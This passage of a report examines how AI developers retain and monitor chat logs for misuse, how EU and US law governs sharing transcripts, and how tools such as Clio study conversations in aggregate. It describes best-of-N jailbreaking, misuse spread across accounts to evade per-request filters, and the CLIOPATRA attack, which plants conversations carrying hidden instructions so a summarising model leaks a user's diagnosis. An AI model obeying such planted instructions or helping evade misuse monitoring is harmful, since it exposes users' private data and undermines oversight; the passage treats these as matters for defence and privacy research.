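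The exception for flagged material is wide. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that Anthropic can keep such content for up to two years and decides for itself what to flag. The customer therefore knows the rule for ordinary conversations but can't predict which ones Anthropic staff might read. The exception helps an investigator only if the automated system flagged the conversation at the time, and a system designed to detect cyberattacks might not flag an agent forwarding a letter.

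### Misuse spread over many requests

Anthropic justified the rule by arguing that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance, 300 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A filter that judged each request alone would block nearly all of them, but its results would not show that the attempts were connected.

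This example does not show that anyone has to keep the text, because a developer could instead count the refusals on each account and suspend any account with too many. Counting works less well if the attacker uses many accounts, and it fails if no single request deserves a refusal. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives an example of requests that don't deserve refusal individually. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask either question for good reasons.

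Real attacks can be more elaborate. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation that Anthropic reported in September, in which an AI agent targeted about 50 organisations, delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

To connect such requests, a developer has to keep some record of the earlier ones. It could keep a topic label instead of the full text, but the label would reflect only what the developer was looking for at the time. If the developer later learned of a new method of attack, it could search stored text for it, but the old labels might not help.

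Anthropic's argument is therefore convincing against systems that check each exchange and keep nothing, but it does not establish that the developer must hold the text or that 30 days is the right retention period. Anthropic did not state in its policy or its later announcement how much additional misuse the stored data had revealed.

### The customers' objections

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports feedback from more than 100 customers. Many accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. Adding another company that holds sensitive data would have required them to notify their own customers and change contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see legally privileged material, drug-safety reports or non-public information. They wanted their own staff, who already have clearance, to review anything the system flagged.

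For a law firm, a reviewer at the AI company would be an outsider reading documents that the firm might otherwise list in a privilege log. Privilege depends on confidentiality, so the review could put that privilege at risk as well as embarrass the firm. Logging every access would help the firm find out who had read a document, but only afterwards.

The objections affected sales and testing. Willing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the rule prompted Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the puzzles. Anthropic had expected resistance, and said in an August risk report quoted by Axios that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors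 did not follow.

### OpenAI's answer: Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not do the same. On August 19, it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero retention, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that serious risks may be visible only across several interactions, but said automated systems could connect those interactions without giving its staff access to the text.

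Under the preview, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer controls. Software examines related interactions together. If it identifies a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert and can decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert, investigates in its own systems, and may share the content with OpenAI to appeal a decision or help with an investigation.

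According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, the system stores only the exchanges that a safety classifier flags and a sample of others. It encrypts these records and writes them to the customer's storage, where the customer must keep them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location, but no copy.

The index resembles a very sparse privilege log. OpenAI could use it to tell an investigator that a record existed and who held it, even though OpenAI could not read the record itself. But an exchange that the classifier missed and the sample did not include would have no stored record. The office agent's session could easily go unrecorded in this way, unless the employer had kept its own log.

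*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that software has to decrypt encrypted text before scanning it, so a promise that employees cannot see the data does not cover the company's systems. Customers have to trust that the software does only what the developer says it does. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses technical ways to support that trust. Confidential computing processes data in protected hardware that the machine's operator cannot look into, and remote attestation lets an outsider check which software is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

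### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic changed its approach in September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards together with Claude Fable 5.1. Monitoring still requires stored conversations, but customers can keep them in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials.

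The system sends each flag to the customer, whose staff decide what happened. Anthropic's announcement mentions no separate alert to Anthropic employees. According to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. That is a weak check if the customer, or someone on its security team, is responsible for the misuse. OpenAI's design is stronger here because OpenAI receives its own signal and doesn't rely on the customer to report.

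The two companies' September and August announcements do not make clear whether the software can connect activity in different customers' storage. An attacker with stolen accounts at three companies might leave a third of the evidence in each one's storage. Anthropic had cited this kind of misuse, spread across accounts, to justify holding the data itself.

### What remains for an investigator

The table compares the designs as the companies and their guides describe them. "Developer" means Anthropic or OpenAI.

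| Design | Who holds the text | What reaches the developer | Who can open it after an incident | What a later investigator could not learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero retention | Only the customer, if it keeps a copy | Results of automated checks on single requests | The customer, if it kept a copy | What anyone wrote, if the customer kept nothing |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic, or the cloud platform | Automated flags, with the text open to approved reviewers | Approved reviewers | The text of unflagged exchanges after 30 days |
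| Private Safety Processing, customer storage | The customer, for flagged and sampled exchanges | Category and severity of an alert | The customer, who may share it | The text of other exchanges, unless the customer logged them |
| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage | OpenAI, under the customer's keys | Category and severity of an alert | The customer, who may share it | The text, if the customer refuses to help |
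| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customer storage | The customer | The customer's report on a flagged case | The customer's own staff | The text, if the customer refuses or has deleted it |

Under the last three designs, an outside investigator must ask the customer for the text. An incident affecting ten companies could require ten requests, and one refusal would leave a gap. A promise by the AI developer to cooperate with investigators would not bind its customers. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, cites the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who says that OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. He says that zero retention moves the burden of investigation but does not remove it. He adds that Private Safety Processing is not a forensic record and that OpenAI has not presented it as one.

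Customer-held storage also protects the customer's secrets better than it protects the user's. In the clinic case, the customer is the worker's employer, and its security team could open the transcript and read the letter the worker wanted to keep from colleagues. The employer also chose to give the agent access to the mailbox, so it might have its own reasons to withhold the transcript from an investigator.

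It is also unclear what a court could demand. In the copyright litigation, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention because it had never stored their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company had addressed whether someone suing the AI developer could obtain logs held by a customer.

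### What had launched by late 2026

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing to customers in phases on September 22, according to Convective. OpenAI's current terms also give it two other options. After written notice, it can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models and store the content in encrypted logs that no person may review unless the law requires it. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep flagged content and have people read it. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier identifies as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review.

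Under the same terms, zero retention does not cover every product. OpenAI's service for running agents is not eligible and stores some data until the customer deletes it. When a model sends data to an outside tool, the tool provider's retention policy applies. If OpenAI has no transcript, an investigator might still find part of the exchange with the company that supplied a connected tool, such as a calendar or mailbox.

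Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers on November 23. Each alert creates a Safety Case, which Pogorelec says contains no prompts or responses, so the customer's staff must look up the conversation in their own storage. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays in the provider's environment, so an investigator has a third company to ask. The safeguards were not yet available on Microsoft Foundry.

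The 30-day rule remains the default for Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception that lets eligible organisations use the Fable models with zero retention until they move to the new system. Anthropic may withdraw the exception, including in response to misuse. While the exception applies, Anthropic does not store those customers' conversations with the Fable models, so an investigator may find that only the customer's own logs, if any, show what happened.

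## What data-protection and privacy law allows and requires

Anyone who holds a log of personal conversations, whether the developer or its customer, needs a lawful reason to keep it and to show it to someone else. In the EU, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information relating to an identifiable person. It also binds companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU. Suppose the office worker lives in Dublin, and the developer wants to keep the session in which its agent forwarded the clinic letter and show it to an outside investigator.

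Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. The developer of a consumer chatbot is normally the controller. With the office agent, the employer is normally the controller and the developer is its processor. But under Article 28(10), a processor that decides to use the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. A developer that studies its customers' chats to make its models safer is probably a controller for that use, so it cannot rely on its contract with the employer alone.

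### Purpose, quantity and time

Under Article 5, a controller must collect data for specific, stated purposes and must not later use it in a way incompatible with those purposes. "Improving our services" would be a weak basis for sending a transcript to an outsider, while "investigating harmful behaviour by our systems, including with independent experts" would be much stronger. If the original purpose did not cover the investigation, Article 6(4) lists factors the developer should weigh, including how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and whether safeguards such as pseudonymisation are in place.

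Data minimisation allows the controller to process only the data its purpose requires. In the clinic case, the controller needs the wording of the worker's instruction but not the worker's name.

The storage limitation principle sets no fixed retention period, but the developer must be able to justify the period it chooses. The AI Act's six-month minimum would justify keeping the logs it requires for a high-risk system, but not everything else stored with them.

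The GDPR sometimes requires a record. Forwarding the letter to fourteen colleagues was probably a personal data breach, since the term covers accidental disclosure. Article 33 requires the controller, here the employer, to document the facts, the effects and the remedy so that the data-protection authority can check them. The employer must also notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The developer must tell the employer about a breach without undue delay.

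### The legitimate-interests test

The developer also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Consent is awkward because the worker can withdraw it, and the other people named in the transcript never gave it. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so a reporting duty under California's SB 53 would not qualify.

That usually leaves legitimate interests as the legal basis. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working note from April, notes that data-protection authorities have already confirmed that companies can rely on this basis to develop and operate AI. Each time, the developer must still pass a three-part test. It must identify a real and lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and check that the affected person's interests and rights do not override it. In the clinic case, the interest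 is finding out why the agent disclosed a confidential letter and preventing it from happening again. The table applies the other two parts of the test to four possible uses.

| Proposed use | Is it necessary? | Likely balance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff read the worker's session after a complaint | Yes, because the tool calls alone look ordinary | Favours the developer if few people have access |
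| An outside investigator reads a copy with the name and treatment masked | Yes, if an internal inquiry would not be credible or expert enough | Favours the developer if a contract forbids copying and re-identification |
| The investigator reads the unmasked copy | Probably not, because the masked copy answers the same questions | Favours the worker |
| The investigator receives 10,000 full sessions from other users | Only in part, because software could first pick out the forwarded messages | Favours the users until the developer narrows the selection |

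A data-protection authority could disagree with any of these judgements, and Article 5(2) requires the developer to demonstrate compliance. The developer should therefore record its reasoning before it shares anything.

### Health and other sensitive data

Even if the developer passes this test, it may use the clinic letter only if it also satisfies Article 9, which prohibits the use of data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and several other matters unless an exception applies. Neither legitimate interests nor AI safety is one of the exceptions.

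For a single incident, the developer could ask the worker for explicit consent. If the worker sues, the developer could rely on the exception for legal claims. The exceptions for substantial public interest and for research need a basis in EU or national law, so a developer cannot invoke them just because its work is useful.

None of this helps much with 10,000 unread sessions. The developer does not know which ones contain health data, and asking every user would be slow and leave gaps. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU Court of Justice held that if a company collects a mixed dataset in bulk and cannot separate out the sensitive items, the prohibition covers the whole dataset, even if it contains only one such item. Almost any large collection of chats probably contains one, which makes Article 9 the hardest part of the GDPR for broad safety reviews.

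EU governments have discussed a new exception for AI. Under the Council of the EU's April note, it would cover only "incidental and residual" sensitive data that a controller did not set out to process while developing or operating an AI system. That might include health details that turn up in a general search of the logs, but the exception would be a poor fit for an investigator who opens the clinic letter on purpose.

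### What people can learn and demand

Article 13 requires a controller to tell users, when it collects their data, why it is collecting the data, on what legal basis, how long it will keep the data, and who will receive it. The notice should therefore mention outside safety investigators before the company sends them any transcripts. Article 14 gives similar rights to people, such as the doctor who signed the clinic letter, whose data came from someone else. The controller must normally inform them within a month, or when it first shares the data if that is sooner. If informing them would take disproportionate effort, it can publish the information instead.

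Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can demand a copy of their data. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the Court of Justice ruled that they can usually also demand the names of those who received it, not just a category such as "independent experts". Later that year, in a case about a Finnish bank, the court held that customers can also learn when and why staff looked at their data, though usually not which employees did so. A developer that logs every time a reviewer opens a conversation would have this information ready.

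Article 17 lets people demand erasure in some circumstances, such as when the controller no longer needs the data. The exceptions cover legal obligations, legal claims and some research, but not AI safety as such. If the worker finds the episode embarrassing and asks the developer to delete the session, the developer would have to argue that it still needs the transcript. If the worker also objects under Article 21, the developer would have to show compelling grounds for keeping it. During the dispute, the worker can use Article 18 to make the developer store the transcript without otherwise using it, which also preserves the evidence.

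If the developer erases the session, Article 19 normally requires it to tell everyone who received a copy. The developer could still keep an entry showing that it deleted one session at a user's request, provided the entry doesn't identify the worker.

### Refusals and the notices that go with them

The GDPR requires its own form of withholding notice. Under Article 12(4), a controller that refuses a request must give its reasons within a month and tell the person that they can complain to a data-protection authority or go to court. If the worker asks for everything the developer holds about the incident, including staff notes that compare several users' sessions, a good reply might read: "We have withheld two pages of notes because they describe private messages written by other users (Article 15(4)). You may complain to the Data Protection Commission or bring a court case."

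In this notice, the developer states how much it withheld, why, and where the person can challenge the decision. The notice is less detailed than a privilege log, and the GDPR does not require a separate entry for each withheld item. But the authority can demand the underlying data and compare it with the explanation, much as a judge can when reviewing withheld documents in private. The person whose data it is has a right to this notice, but a safety investigator has no equivalent right. The GDPR may allow a developer to share a transcript with an investigator but does not require it to.

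Article 23 of the GDPR lets the EU and its member states restrict people's rights over their personal data by law, for purposes such as public security, criminal investigations and regulatory inspections. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate. A company cannot create one by calling its safety review confidential. A law that restricts these rights should also give people a right to be told about the restriction, where relevant, unless telling them would defeat its purpose. That exception resembles the "neither confirm nor deny" reply in freedom-of-information law.

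### Masked logs after *EDPS v SRB*

A developer might hope to avoid most of these duties by masking the logs before sharing them. The EU Court of Justice considered a similar transfer in *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that handles failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them their comments would be shared with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled its decision.

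On September 4, 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). It held that the comments related to the commenters simply because they expressed the commenters' opinions. But pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient if the coding effectively prevents that recipient from identifying the commenters. The SRB still had to tell them about Deloitte, because the duty to inform applies when the controller collects the data and depends on whether the controller can identify the commenters.

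The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions. *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation the same way, so the ruling matters to private companies too.

A masked transcript is still personal data for a developer that keeps the original log or the key to the codes. The developer needs a legal basis to share the transcript and must tell users to whom it will be disclosed. The investigator may have no GDPR duties for the same file, but only if the investigator has no realistic way to identify the worker. A copy with neutral labels and no key might meet this standard. If the copy also showed the fourteen email addresses and the date of the absence, the investigator could identify the worker with one phone call. A regulator with the power to demand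 the key might be able to identify the worker from either copy.

Chats are probably harder to mask than comments about a bank, because people write freely about their jobs, families and illnesses. Publishing an excerpt is also risky because the fourteen colleagues would recognise the story even without names. An investigator should therefore treat masked logs as personal data unless someone has seriously tried, and failed, to identify the people in them.

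### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The Commission would also have gained the power to specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a Truth on the Market commentary, describes the new definition as putting the court's approach into law. The commentary's publisher had lobbied for both changes.

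The EU's data-protection authorities disagreed. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, as saying the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the authorities also objected to letting the Commission decide what falls outside the law.

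National governments sided with the authorities. Their negotiating position, agreed in October 2026, keeps the existing definition and adds provisions on pseudonymisation. The Council of the EU's April note explains an earlier draft of these provisions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, would issue an opinion on how to judge whether pseudonymisation prevents a recipient from identifying people. The opinion would not bind companies directly, but it would give developers and investigators a clearer standard for masked logs.

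The European Parliament has not yet settled its position, and negotiations with the governments cannot start until it does. *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026) reported in July that Marina Kaljurand, who is helping to draft that position, also opposes changing the definition of personal data. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December that talks in the Parliament had paused because its largest political group was split. For now, the existing definition applies, as the court interpreted it in *EDPS v SRB*.

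### The Stored Communications Act

The US has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR. The federal law most likely to restrict the sharing of chats is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with email and rented computer storage in mind. Section 2702 forbids certain providers that serve the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of communications unless an exception applies. The ban covers disclosure to private investigators as well as the police.

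Masking names helps less under the Act than under the GDPR. The Act protects the content of a message whether or not a reader can identify the sender, so it could still cover the clinic letter with the worker's name removed. It protects metadata less strongly. A provider may give metadata to a private investigator, but generally may give it to a government body only with legal process, with consent or in an emergency. An outside evaluator might therefore receive session times and tool names that a regulator would generally need legal process to get.

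Whether the Act covers AI developers is unsettled. One category it covers is services that let users send and receive communications. But a chatbot user writes to the developer's own system, so the developer may count as the recipient, and a recipient can consent to disclosure. The other category, services that store or process data for customers, seems a better fit. But the Act protects contents in this category only if the provider has no authority to access them for other purposes, and many developers' terms let them use chats for training. In 2024 a California appeals court held that the Act did not protect content on Snap's and Meta's services, because both companies could use it for their own business purposes. The state's supreme court then agreed to review the ruling. If courts apply the same reasoning to chatbots, the Act will restrict disclosure most for developers that promise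 to limit their own access to users' chats.

If the Act applies, a developer needs an exception to disclose a conversation, and none covers safety research. One exception allows disclosure in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, but only to government bodies. Another allows disclosure necessary to provide the service or to protect the provider's rights or property. It might cover a contractor investigating an attack on the developer, but it would be hard to apply to a general safety audit. Consent is the safest basis for disclosure. For some services the subscriber can give it, so the employer might be able to consent to disclosure of the clinic session even if the worker objected.

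### Company promises

Developers also limit their own use of logs, and reviewers can easily mistake these limits for legal ones.

| Limit | Source | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| No use of health data without an exception | GDPR, Article 9 | The person, by explicit consent, or lawmakers |
| No disclosure of message contents | Stored Communications Act, if it applies | The sender or recipient, and sometimes the subscriber |
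| No storage after answering | Zero-retention contract | The developer and customer together, or the developer alone if the terms allow it |
| Deletion after 30 days | Anthropic's retention policy | Anthropic, by changing the policy |

Breaking a promise can still have legal consequences. A customer may sue for breach of contract, and the US Federal Trade Commission can treat a false privacy statement as a deceptive practice. But a developer can usually change its own policy for future data, which it cannot do with a statute. If a developer refuses to share a transcript "for privacy reasons", the reviewer should ask which rule prevents it, because a customer can waive a contract term and the developer can make an exception to its own policy unless it has bound itself to users.

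### *United States v. Heppner*

A company's privacy terms can also affect whether its users' chats are privileged. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case in New York, investigators with a search warrant seized devices holding about 31 documents that recorded the defendant's exchanges with an AI system. *Privilege in the Age of AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that he had used the system to prepare reports on possible defence strategies after receiving a grand jury subpoena. His lawyers had not asked him to do this, though he later gave them the documents.

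In February 2026 the court held that the documents were not privileged because the AI system was not a lawyer and the conversations were not confidential. The provider had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and the system's outputs, used them for training, and might disclose them to others, including the authorities. Sending the documents to a lawyer afterwards did not make them privileged. The court also rejected work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation, because the defendant had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

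The ruling does not give investigators a right to anyone's chats. The documents came from the defendant's own devices, so the court did not have to decide when a provider may hand over its logs. Other courts have been more protective of people who represent themselves. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* notes that the courts in *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X* protected these litigants' AI-assisted work.

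*Heppner* also complicates safety reviews. To comply with the GDPR, a developer should tell users that outside investigators may read their conversations, but in a US court the same notice might help an opponent argue that those conversations were never confidential. Morrison Foerster suggests that business contracts limiting access, retention and training could strengthen a confidentiality claim, but doubts they would be enough unless a lawyer had directed the work.

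### The proposal for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for an "AI privilege", arguing that people confide in chatbots much as they do in doctors, lawyers or therapists. Without one, a chat about a divorce or a dispute at work can become evidence. The 20 million conversations that OpenAI had to produce in the copyright litigation mostly belonged to people with no connection to the case. A privilege would protect such users more strongly than masking or court limits on who may see their conversations.

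Critics reply that the law does not protect a conversation merely because it is intimate. Courts can order people to hand over diaries and messages to friends. The International Center for Law & Economics cites the legal scholar Ira Robbins, who argues that existing privileges usually protect relationships in which a professional has defined duties and is accountable for meeting them. AI companies owe no comparable duties. People also use the same chatbot to search the web, write software and ask about an illness, so a privilege for every conversation would cover much that has little to do with confidential advice. Companies might also route damaging material through a chatbot to keep it out of court.

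Hiding chats from a court is also hard to justify while the developer can read them for training or advertising. The International Center for Law & Economics suggests that a credible privilege might require developers to be legally or technically unable to read protected conversations. It says a more immediate safeguard is to use systems that process text without letting the provider see or keep it, because a company generally cannot hand over what it cannot access. This protection would not cover copies on the user's device or text sent out for human safety review.

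Either approach could obstruct an investigation of the clinic incident. The developer could not show an investigator a session it could not read, and sharing a privileged session might waive the privilege. Lawmakers could avoid the second problem by limiting the privilege to uses such as legal or medical advice and providing that disclosure to an approved safety reviewer does not waive it. They would also have to decide whether the privilege covers both what the user wrote and what the agent did. If it covered both, a developer could invoke the worker's privilege to hide its own agent's mistake.

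## Studying conversations in aggregate without reading them

Software can turn many conversations into group-level results, such as the share of users who asked for help with a cover letter, so a developer can learn from its logs without any employee or investigator having to read what a particular user wrote. The GDPR still applies, because automated analysis of chats is also a use of personal data. A safety reviewer needs to know how well these methods protect users and which kinds of harm their results can reveal.

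### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built to study conversations in aggregate, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Language models do most of the reading, and analysing 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $49. The table uses invented results to show how the session with the clinic letter might pass through the system.

| Step | What Clio does | Result for the clinic session |
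|---|---|---|
| Extract facets | A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details | "Tell colleagues about an absence" |
| Group | Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups similar answers | The session joins 400 others about leave and absences |
| Drop small groups | Software discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts | The group is large enough to stay |
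| Summarise | A model writes a title and description for each group from a sample of its members | "Write messages about leave and absences" |
| Audit | A model removes any group whose description contains private information | The description is harmless, so the group stays |

Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad category such as writing help and move down to narrower ones. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, to include details that could identify a small organisation or community, such as a business with 15 staff or a village of 100 people.

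In this example, Clio protects the worker well, because neither the name nor the treatment gets past the first step. But that step also removes the agent's mistake, because the question was about what the user wanted. An analyst could instead ask whether the agent did anything the user had told it not to do. The answer might record the forwarded letter, but the mistake would reach the final report only if enough other sessions had a similar one.

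To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio assigned them to the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final group descriptions. They offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, which they consider difficult to provide for free-form text. Instead, they rely on each layer of protection to catch what the others miss, and they acknowledge that several layers could fail in the same way.

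### Clio as a safety tool

Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse, but with weaker privacy protections. For this purpose, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Without these changes, Anthropic could see that a group of people was breaking its rules but could not act against them.

Clio is most useful for finding patterns that no single conversation reveals. In one case it found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable on its own, but staff investigated the accounts, found they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. Staff also used Clio to look for harms they had not predicted, both after Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections.

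Clio also helped Anthropic find errors in its safety classifiers, the automated filters that flag harmful conversations. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and staff looked for groups of conversations where the ratings didn't match the filters' results. The filters wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications and discussions of monsters' combat scores in Dungeons & Dragons. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

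Tamkin and colleagues treat such results as leads. Anthropic does not penalise an account solely because of the group Clio puts it in, and authorised staff read flagged conversations before deciding whether to act. Clio also can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent, because a model may misread a conversation or the software may put it in the wrong group.

### CanaryBench: secrets that reach the summaries

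Group descriptions can leak private details if the model copies them from a conversation. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, January 2026) measured this with "canaries", unique strings such as invented email addresses planted in test data. It assumed an adversary who can read only the published descriptions. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations, planted canaries at a rate of 60%, grouped the conversations by topic, and checked whether any canary appeared word for word in a description.

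When the descriptions quoted example conversations, planted canaries leaked from 50 of the 52 groups that contained them. Each description quoted only a few conversations, so just 51 of the 1,835 canaries leaked, or about 2.8%.

Mehta then published only groups with at least 25 conversations and filtered out text that looked like an email address, phone number or similar identifier. No canaries leaked, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32.

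Both results should be read with some caution. The high leak rate applies to descriptions that quote users, whereas Clio has a model describe a group's common themes and tells it to leave out private information. The zero makes Mehta's filter look better than it is, because the filter included patterns designed to match the canaries. It would miss a phrase such as "the only heart surgeon in a small coastal town". A minimum of 25 conversations also offers little protection if one person wrote all of them, which is why Clio counts accounts too.

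### CLIOPATRA: an attacker who adds conversations

A stronger attacker can also add conversations to the logs. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, March 2026) showed how this could defeat all of Clio's protections at once. The attacker knows a user's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis the user mentioned to a chatbot. The attacker also knows which models Clio uses, the minimum group size and a list of possible diseases.

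The attacker writes conversations that resemble the user's, so that Clio is likely to group them together. These planted conversations bring the group up to the minimum size. They also contain hidden instructions that lead the summarising model to include the diagnosis in the group's description, where the attacker can read it.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They ran it on 100 artificial medical chats, each mixed with 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI models. The results differed widely across the four families of models they tried.

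| Measure | Copy using Claude models | Copy using Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses from guessing, without Clio's output | 22% | 22% |
| Correct diagnoses from the attack, with guesses where it found nothing | 34% | 71% |
| Same, with another AI model interpreting the output | 39% | 81% |
| Users for whom the attacker found a diagnosis without guessing | 17% | 65% |
| Share of those diagnoses that were correct | 100% | 98.4% |

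Annamalai and colleagues lead with the 65% figure, which comes from Alibaba's Qwen models. The copy with Claude models is closer to Anthropic's system, although one of the original models was no longer available. In that copy, the attack revealed fewer people's diagnoses, but the attacker could be confident about each one.

The attack also became less effective as the number of other conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it exposed 26% of users in a set of 1,000 chats, 8% in 10,000 and 2% in 100,000. Each user therefore faces less risk in a larger study, but the exposed 2% would still lose their privacy completely.

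Annamalai and colleagues left Clio's final audit out of their main experiment and tested it separately on 163 descriptions that had revealed a diagnosis. The auditing model flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score. Its explanation was that age, gender and common symptoms do not identify anyone. But someone who already knows these details about a user can combine them to recognise that person.

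### Anthropic's reply

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk and described some possible defences. Anthropic gave a fuller answer in August in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). It publishes a study's dates only after the study ends, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the study period or the researchers' questions. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough group and get past automated and human review. Anthropic considers this possible but "far out of proportion to the reward".

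Random sampling is the strongest part of this argument. Suppose a study randomly samples 250,000 conversations from 100 million, so each has a 1 in 400 chance of inclusion. An attacker who wants about 50 planted conversations in the sample must write 20,000, and the target's own conversation would still be left out 399 times out of 400.

Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers and people they know may learn the details of a study in advance, and that malicious actors reportedly already send AI services huge numbers of conversations. This weakens Anthropic's points about timing and volume, but an attacker still can't ensure that the target's conversation is in the sample. The protection therefore comes mostly from sampling, and would disappear if a developer analysed every conversation and published the results.

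### Differential privacy and Urania

Even counts can reveal something about one person. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which users' frustration was "low" in 70% and "medium" in 29%. If the developer withholds the third figure because it is too small, readers can still work out that one conversation was "high". Differential privacy prevents such exact subtraction by adding random noise to the results and limiting how much any one conversation can change them.

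To define the limit, imagine two collections of conversations that are identical except that one includes yours. For any result the analysis might produce, differential privacy requires:

P(result with your conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two collections swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how much your conversation can change the probability of a result, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. Delta (δ) is an extra allowance, usually tiny, for exceeding that limit. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, a result that has a 1% chance without your conversation has at most about a 2.7% chance with it, because e^ε is about 2.72. This limits how much someone who sees the result can learn about whether your conversation was in the data.

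*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a simplified version of Clio. The system, developed at Google, first finds the centres of the groups with a method that adds noise. It then adds noise to each group's size and skips any group whose noisy size is too small. It samples conversations from each remaining group, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model describes the group using only the most common keywords.

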